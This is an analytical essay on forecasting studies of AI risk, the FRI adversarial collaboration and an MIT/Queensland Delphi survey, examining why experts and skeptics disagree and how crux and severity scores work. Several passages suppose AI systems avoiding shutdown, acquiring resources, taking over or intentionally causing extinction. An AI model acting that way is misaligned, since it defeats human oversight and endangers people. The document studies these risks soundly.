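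*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after several stages and four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a broader class of AI catastrophes, the experts' median was 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

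The groups' forecasts were much closer for nearer events. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. The groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which so far gives little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. The tournament covered separate dangers, but each forecaster still gave a single overall estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, so the results showed a large gap without identifying which part of the argument produced it.

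### Worry about unrelated risks

The specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every cause of extinction in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the difference was much larger for AI. Since AI and nuclear war are largely separate dangers, part of each forecast may reflect a general view of how fragile humanity is. If so, one person's ratings of twenty risks would amount to fewer than twenty independent judgments.

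Suppose one expert gives a 6% chance of extinction from AI and 2% from nuclear war, while another gives 0.6% and 0.2%. A table of their scores would show two tenfold disagreements, but both experts think AI is three times as dangerous as nuclear war, so a single difference in general pessimism could explain both gaps. Dividing each expert's rating of AI by their rating of another risk is one way to check. In the tournament, this would shrink the gap over AI but not remove it, because the specialists' extra worry was greatest for AI.

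This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that the people most worried about AI within each group were also the most worried about everything else. The pattern could also have causes other than general pessimism. Someone who believes that governments handle emergencies badly has a good reason to raise every estimate, and people who expect catastrophes are probably more likely to become specialists in them. Still, the pattern resembles the one among Carlsmith's reviewers, whose estimates tended to be high or low on several premises at once.

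### Bringing the camps back together

Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test of whether participants could persuade each other. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Others complained that team discussion had declined or that none of the specialists had substantial expertise in machine learning.

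The Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations in a second project, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on the evidence that would change their minds. The institute released the results in March 2024, and *Risk Analysis* published a journal version in December 2025.

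The organizers chose 11 skeptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the "concerned" camp, the organizers looked for 11 people likely to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers also wanted people who would cooperate, so both camps were probably more patient with opponents than the average person who shares their views.

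Everyone forecast the same "ultimate question", whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

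This definition is narrower than those in Carlsmith's report and the AI Impacts surveys, where permanent disempowerment is enough. It excludes an AI takeover that leaves a large population and a working economy.

Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

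### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio between them fell by a third, from 250 to 167. The ratio between the means hardly changed, going from 53 to 52. No concerned participant ever gave a lower figure than any skeptic, but by the end the highest figure from a skeptic and the lowest from a concerned participant were only 0.4 percentage points apart.

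Events outside the project seem to have caused much of even this small movement. GPT-4 had just appeared, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three credited the policy response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another mentioned a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which was defined as a separate outcome, and the last gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

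Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's lists of its opponents' arguments closely matched the opponents' own. The skeptics had also spent two working weeks on the subject, yet their median rose by only 0.02 points, which is some evidence against Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity with the literature drives skepticism. But the organizers had picked people who stayed below 1% in the earlier tournament, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Listing arguments is also an easy test of understanding, and some participants on both sides still thought the other camp had misunderstood them.

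### How the organizers scored a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organizers turned 33 into questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes, and four into questions that each participant studied for about an hour. Some of the four were fuller versions of flash questions.

Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. Each participant gave a probability for C and a probability for U if C happens. The organizers then worked out the probability of U if C does not happen, using the rule that the two possibilities must average out to the participant's current forecast:

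P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

From these numbers they calculated the value of information, which measures how much a participant expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happened:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where

D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The logarithms are to base 10. D is the expected improvement in a forecaster's log score from using p instead of q, if p is correct. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A crux therefore scores well only if it has a real chance of happening and would change the forecast substantially. Without the weighting by probability, the list would consist mostly of alarming events that nobody expects.

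The skeptics' scores were bound to be tiny, because someone who is almost sure that there will be no catastrophe can learn little more about whether one will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also divide each person's score by the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether U happens. The maximum is 0.24 for a forecaster who gives U a 25% probability and 0.0034 for one who gives it 0.1%.

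### One crux worked through

The best crux for bringing the camps together concerned METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

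| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 19.4% | 0.196% |

Putting Yael's numbers into the formula gives a value of information of 0.0032, about 1.4% of Yael's maximum. Blake's is about 0.01% of the maximum, because Blake's forecast would barely change whichever way the question resolved.

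The organizers calculated a second score, the value of discrimination, to find out whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. The organizers combined the pair's probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so learning the answer would be expected to narrow their gap by about one point.

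Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They calculate how much each person's expected log score would improve by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, then add the two gains. They also report a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but they appear to have calculated the second figure by applying the logarithmic 5.35% reduction to the gap in points. By either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

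The predicted narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely. Yael's probabilities are consistent, so Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. The average of Yael's two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which is where Yael started. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes is right, and falls to about 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right.

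The effect is larger when two people disagree more about the crux itself. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of a yes at 1%, and Riley, who was concerned, put it at 55%. The same question would close 23% of their disagreement.

### What the cruxes explain

The organizers scored every question for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The METR question, in its long or flash version, was the best crux for 49 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. So 5% is the result for a typical pair on the most useful question found. It may be a little too high, since the best of several dozen noisy scores is usually high partly by luck.

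The camps would still disagree whichever way the question was answered. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic thought a yes only 1% likely. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a no, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics mostly distrust theoretical arguments and are waiting for demonstrations. The concerned participants expect those demonstrations strongly enough that a few years without them would slightly reduce their concern.

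A low forecast also limits how much any crux can be expected to change it. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%. The cruxes also resolve by 2030, decades before the risk forecasts end in 2100. The organizers may have missed better questions, and they did not ask how participants would respond if several cruxes happened together. The 5% from one crux and the 3% from another can't simply be added, because the same underlying developments could cause both.

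Other questions would push the camps further apart. Participants forecast whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's would not change. Both camps thought this unlikely, and if it did not happen, the concerned participants would become more worried, so the expected disagreement for the typical pair would grow by about 10%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the one with the highest value of information for each camp was about whether people who reason as it does would change their minds. For the concerned camp it was the question about alignment researchers, and for the skeptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

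In some cases the camps agreed on how likely an event was but disagreed on how much it would change the risk of catastrophe. The median forecast in both camps was a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. If there were such a solution, the median concerned participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1%.

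People within the camps also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk. If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither. Some would take such growth as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control, others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Averages for each camp hide these differences, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data release includes each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so others can look for subgroups within the camps.

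### Agreement over a longer period

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and the resulting survey showed more clearly than the cruxes did where the two camps disagreed. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The last four rows cover any of three bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

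| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Human misuse of AI greatly lowers well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
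| Any bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any bad outcome, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any bad outcome, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any bad outcome over the whole period | 40% | 30% |

The camps agreed that powerful AI will arrive this century. Their estimates of the probability that it will deliberately wipe out humanity differed by a factor of 600, compared with a factor of about 17 for the probability that people will use AI to cause extinction. The camps therefore disagree much less about AI's capabilities than about what goals and how much power capable systems will have, and whether anyone can stop them.

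Rosenberg and colleagues treat the 40% and 30% in the last row as substantial agreement, but the two camps expect very different things. The concerned camp put most of its probability before 2100, and much of that on extinction. The skeptics spread theirs over a thousand years, and almost all of their 7.6% before 2100 was for harms short of extinction. As with the hypothetical experts who both arrived at 2%, the total hides a disagreement that matters for policy, since a danger expected by 2050 needs different preparations from one expected in 2700. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, which can happen because the median answer for each period may come from a different person.

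The choice of outcome also changes the apparent size of the gap. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between them is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, in part because many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill the last survivors. But the difference is larger in percentage points, at 31.

The camps differed most plainly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Skeptics who expected powerful AI by 2100 still predicted a long delay before this happened, because some important tasks might still need people, robots might improve more slowly than software, and high costs or political decisions might keep the systems out of use.

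### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think the dispute over AI comes partly from older disagreements about how to make predictions. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will keep living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

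Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned camp was over the long chain of events needed for extinction. Teshi, a concerned participant, reasoned as Soares did and treated survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Scoring the steps more carefully can't settle this dispute, because the two camps disagree about which outcome requires them.

These explanations fit what the participants wrote, but they are an interpretation of a debate among 22 people. The organizers did not measure worldviews separately or test whether those worldviews predict forecasts on other subjects. The skeptics may also have given low probabilities because they lacked evidence for catastrophe rather than because they had evidence against it, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

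### Limits of the comparison

The project had no group that only debated the risk or only scored cruxes, so its results can't show whether scoring narrowed the disagreement. The organizers could have randomly assigned half of the pairs to unstructured conversation, but with 11 people on each side, they could have detected only a very large difference.

The conditional forecasts were unstable. One question was about "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then one with ten times the deaths or damage within three years. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if this happened. In the one-hour version, which had some clarifications, the median was 17%, below the camp's unconditional forecast. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.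 Presumably, some participants expected the disasters to provoke a strong response, while others took them as proof that control was already failing.

Participants also seem to have predicted their own reactions badly. Many concerned forecasters said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention. These reactions could be consistent, since a general change in political mood may matter more than any single law, but they still give reason to doubt that someone who predicts a two-point change after a METR finding would make one.

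Several questions would be hard to resolve fairly. Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote that the METR forecast varied "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown. James, a skeptic, pointed out that a system might have the three abilities only barely. When asked to assume the answer is "yes", a skeptic may picture a system that barely qualifies, while a concerned participant pictures one that governments can't switch off, so their conditional forecasts would be for different events. The concerned camp would also choose the panel that judged whether alignment had a theoretical solution, which gave the skeptics little reason to trust the result. No panel could confirm either outcome in the ultimate question, extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

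Modest changes of belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects, in which about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. All of them had finished a collaboration, so the survey leaves out any that broke down. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, while the AI forecasters had to wait for events.

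Most of the crux questions resolve by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it plans to use the earlier tournament's 2030 questions to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risk. The answer to the METR question will give some evidence on whether Blake's 15% or Yael's 31.5% was the better forecast, but much less on whether Yael was right to go up to 30.5% after a yes, or Blake to stay near 0.2%.

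## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts rated how severe the harm from each risk would be, who is vulnerable to it, and who is responsible for preventing it. They did not debate the risks in person or know who had given which answer, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to debate a single risk. The researchers published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

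### Three anonymous rounds

In each round of a Delphi study, experts give answers and reasons, and the organizers circulate an anonymous summary of both before the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to the most senior person in the group. Reading each other's reasons should also help experts who disagree only because one of them misunderstood a definition. MIT's Sloan School of Management describes the aim as clarifying where experts agree and disagree.

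A Delphi study can take months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cut this to minutes by replacing the human panelists with large language models. In one comparison, the simulated panel's answers were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' answers were to each other. Agreement within one panel therefore doesn't mean another panel would reach the same answer.

The MIT and Queensland team held its rounds in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, experts saw histograms of the group's earlier ratings, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. The organizers note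 that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but a different group rated each risk, so one risk may have scored higher than another because the people who study it are more worried in general. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have goals of their own is also unlikely to claim expertise in AI that pursues its own goals, so the ratings for that risk may leave out some of the sharpest disagreement in the field.

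The comments in the supplement show some experts changing their minds and others keeping their positions. One raised several ratings for the education sector from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written about schools' use of AI tools. Another insisted that every kind of organization was at least highly vulnerable to false information, but acknowledged that this might not be the consensus. The organizers chose the comments to illustrate a range of reasoning, so the selection doesn't show which response was more common.

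The paper and its supplement do not report whether the experts' answers moved closer together between rounds, and MIT FutureTech's online charts of severity don't compare rounds. The organizers say that all their data are public, so anyone with the ratings from each round could calculate the change after excluding the 58 people who did not finish.

A smaller spread in the third round could come from the feedback rather than the scoring. A stable spread would also be hard to interpret, because the organizers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. An unchanged rating could mean that the expert had considered the other arguments and rejected them, or had only clicked through to the next page.

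### Spreading 100 points over five levels

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech words the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Experts answered it for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no further steps against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

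The rubric defined each level for ten areas of harm, four of which appear below. The other six were damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human or civil rights.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
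| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
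| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Global loss of privacy |

The organizers summarized each set of points as an expected severity, which is the average level weighted by probability:

expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. With these levels scored from 1 to 5, the expected severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

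Two experts can have the same expected severity score but expect very different outcomes. Suppose Expert C gives all 100 points to substantial harm, for a score of 3. Expert D gives 50 points to negligible and 50 to catastrophic, which also scores 3 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5). If the harm is physical, C expects at most 99 casualties. D sees an even chance of more than a million deaths, so D's expected number of deaths is over 500,000, more than 5,000 times C's maximum. C has good reason to prepare for a steady, moderate problem, while D would probably want to find out first which of the two outcomes is coming.

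The score is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes because it rises by one at each level, while the harm can increase a hundredfold or more. Moving ten percentage points of probability from negligible to minor raises the score by 0.1, as much as moving them from severe to catastrophic. Under business as usual, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49, but the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

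Asking for a full distribution was still a good choice. If the organizers had asked for one level per risk, D would have had to pick one despite being evenly split. The 100 points record each expert's uncertainty, so anyone with the individual answers can tell C from D. An analyst loses that information later by reducing each distribution to a score or averaging the distributions across the panel.

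### What the averages conceal

The study's main finding is that for 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% under business as usual. An average alone doesn't show how much the experts agreed, since an average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that half said 0% and half said 40%.

Some public descriptions make this harder to notice. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* describes one chart of these results as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". But experts gave points to the levels rather than choosing one, and MIT FutureTech says its own chart shows the average points given to each level. A reader of the first description could wrongly think that about a fifth of experts expect dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe and the rest do not.

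The paper gives no standard deviation for the experts' probabilities, but its confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for an average is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For dangerous capabilities, the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and 120 experts said they knew the subject. The standard deviation is therefore about 9.5 / 3.92 × √120, or 27 percentage points. The same calculation for the five risks with the highest mean severity gives:

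| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | Experts | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 | 29 points |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 | 20 points |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 | 20 points |

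If only four in five of the experts answered in the final round, these estimated standard deviations would be about a tenth lower, but each would still be larger than the average beside it. Since no one can answer below zero, this suggests that many experts answered close to zero and a minority answered far above the average. A panel split evenly between 0% and 40% has a standard deviation of 20 points, so the experts were probably more divided than that on the first three risks.

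The spread is also about as large as the 23-point spread among researchers who answered AI Impacts' unscored question about extinction in 2023. The two studies asked about different events and recruited different people, so comparing them can't show what effect scoring had. But the comparison gives no sign that shared definitions and two rounds of feedback produced close agreement about catastrophe. The organizers likewise write that typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", while experts diverged sharply on how probable catastrophe was.

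Experts who give the same probability may still disagree, because the top level covers everything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction. If two experts both answer 20%, one may be thinking of online fraud and the other of human extinction. The study therefore provides little evidence about how far experts disagree on existential risk. The paper compares its results with forecasting tournaments, where the probabilities for catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, so the definitions could explain much of the difference.

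### What counted as consensus

Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales, from "not at all" to "extremely vulnerable" or "primarily responsible". They rated both for seven kinds of actor, such as developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators, and people who use AI. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy.

The organizers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and some chart captions mention only the first condition. The organizers did not apply a consensus rule to severity, because a rule for single ratings does not suit answers spread over five levels.

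Experts can reach consensus under this rule even when some strongly disagree. If 61 of 100 experts answer 5, 29 answer 4 and 10 answer 1, the rating still counts as consensus, although a tenth of the panel thinks the group is not vulnerable at all. That may be reasonable for a summary, but readers who see only that a rating reached consensus won't know about the ten dissenters.

The experts agreed much more at the top of the scale than in the middle. They reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of an actor and a risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Ratings of sectors and of responsibility followed a similar pattern. Experts largely agreed that the information and national security sectors are highly vulnerable and that hotels and restaurants are much less so, but disagreed about the sectors in between.

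Some of this pattern probably comes from the scale. Suppose experts' underlying views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert gives the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the views center on 3, about 38% of experts will answer 3, and 87% will answer 2, 3 or 4, which fails every version of the consensus rule. If the views center on 5, experts whose views lie above 5 still have to answer 5. About 69% will then answer 5, and 93% will answer 4 or 5, which passes every version. The experts disagree equally in both cases, but the top of the scale hides some of the disagreement in the second.

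This ceiling effect could account for much of the difference between 81% and 14%. Some cases are also easier to judge than others. And a median of 3 can come from experts who agree that the danger is moderate or from experts split between low and high scores. Histograms for each combination would distinguish between these possibilities. The organizers showed them to the experts, and publishing them all alongside the medians would make the results much easier to interpret.

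### Different readings of the same rubric

The study's rubric removed some disagreements about definitions but introduced others, because it had to cover ten kinds of harm on a single scale. The organizers acknowledge that the harms described at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths that share its level.

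The ratio of money to lives also changes from level to level. At the top of "substantial", 99 casualties are paired with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. At the bottom of "catastrophic", a million deaths are paired with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. An expert who thinks mainly about money can therefore reach the top level much sooner than one who thinks mainly about deaths.

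The organizers told experts to use the highest applicable level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a catastrophe in any one of the ten areas was enough to count. If an expert sees a 2% chance of catastrophe in each area, and the areas are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The areas are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be several times the 2% from an expert who considers only deaths, even if the two agree about AI.

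The published question also leaves unclear whether to add up losses over the five years. One expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". That number isn't in the rubric, so the expert seems to have divided $100 billion by five. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain. Someone who imagines a single disaster costing $100 billion would give a far lower probability.

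Experts also disagreed about whether to subtract benefits. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. That loss counts as catastrophic, but the expert thought it could happen in a future that was good for society overall. The expert called the question "severely flawed" because AI had already caused substantial harm by this standard and would continue to do so even if its benefits were greater.

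It was similarly unclear how much harm to attribute to AI. After reading other comments, one expert still asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, the formula may not be what harms them. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarized the study for the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would be much different if they covered every source of each harm, not just AI. If not, Grilo suggested, AI might just have become associated with existing dangers.

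The financial scale also had a gap. The lower limit for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey while explaining their thinking aloud found this too low, since some existing damage exceeds it. The organizers raised the limit to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss belonged to no level. They didn't add a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey too demanding. An expert who sees a 40% chance of a loss in the gap could put those 40 points under either "severe" or "catastrophic", which would change the expected severity by 0.4 and the probability of catastrophe by 40 percentage points.

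The scenario with mitigations lowered the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, but it left even more room for interpretation because the organizers did not say which measures it included. They worried that any specific number, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Two experts who agree about the technology could therefore give different probabilities because one pictures strict testing requirements and the other voluntary guidelines.

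The ratings for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer, are impossible to interpret because experts rated different kinds of harm. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems, so the organizers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. One expert, who rated harm to AI systems, was more than 99.999% sure that the risk wasn't real, but added that if AI systems could suffer, the amount of suffering might be far worse than in all factory farming. Another, who mostly rated harm to people, thought some harm was almost certain because people would make bad decisions after wrongly concluding that AI systems had feelings. The organizers left these ratings out of the main charts and warned against treating them as a judgment of the risk's importance. But the paper still includes them in its claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

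The severity ratings still have some value despite these problems. For instance, the same people used the same rubric for both scenarios, so the direction of the change between scenarios is probably more reliable than either set of probabilities. But part of the spread comes from different interpretations of the question rather than real disagreement about AI, and the published averages don't show how large that part is.

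### An unscored question gave a different ranking

All 272 experts also chose, without using a rubric, up to three of the 24 risks that they were most concerned about over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality, tied at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of experts, so even the most popular choice got only about twice the share expected by chance.

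The two rankings partly agree. Weapons and power centralization were near the top of both, but overreliance on AI was eighth in the list of concerns and twentieth by severity. The organizers suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity rubric doesn't fully capture.

Several comments support the second explanation. One expert passed over likely risks that institutions would probably learn to manage and chose ones that would be hard to reverse, including overreliance. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because people would neglect it. A third weighed likelihood against the scale of harm, which is much closer to what the rubric measures. Without a rubric, the experts used different criteria, and the percentages don't show how many people used each one. The severity scores follow a rubric, but it has no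 separate measure of whether a harm is reversible or neglected, even if an expert thinks those matter most.

All the experts could choose overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it rated its severity, so this is not a clean comparison of scored and unscored judgment. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether those 111 also ranked overreliance higher as a concern than their own severity scores would predict. If they did, the difference would come from the question rather than from who answered it.

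### Disagreements about facts and about values

The organizers describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, because it depends on values. For example, data cannot settle how much blame a company deserves for renting out computing power that someone else uses to build a harmful system. For severity, they point to the lack of historical cases, especially for risks such as AI pursuing its own goals.

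This distinction is useful but too simple, as the experts' comments show. The organizers defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how much an actor depends on or interacts with AI) and sensitivity (how much the actor would suffer if something went wrong). One expert objected to the median rating of "highly vulnerable" for users facing attacks on AI systems, writing that users would suffer from such an attack but that developers and the companies that deploy AI are the ones exposed to it. That expert might have agreed with the rest of the panel about both exposure and sensitivity and disagreed only about how to combine them, in which case more evidence about attacks would not resolve the disagreement.

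Responsibility had three parts: the obligation to act, the ability to act, and the extent to which an actor causes the harm. One expert rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud and compared them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them. Another thought governments and regulators had "extreme responsibility", more than private companies, because only they could protect the public and enforce rules. The first expert seems to have been thinking mostly about who causes the harm, and the second about who has the duty and power to prevent it. They could well agree that governments cause little AI fraud and have considerable power to reduce it.

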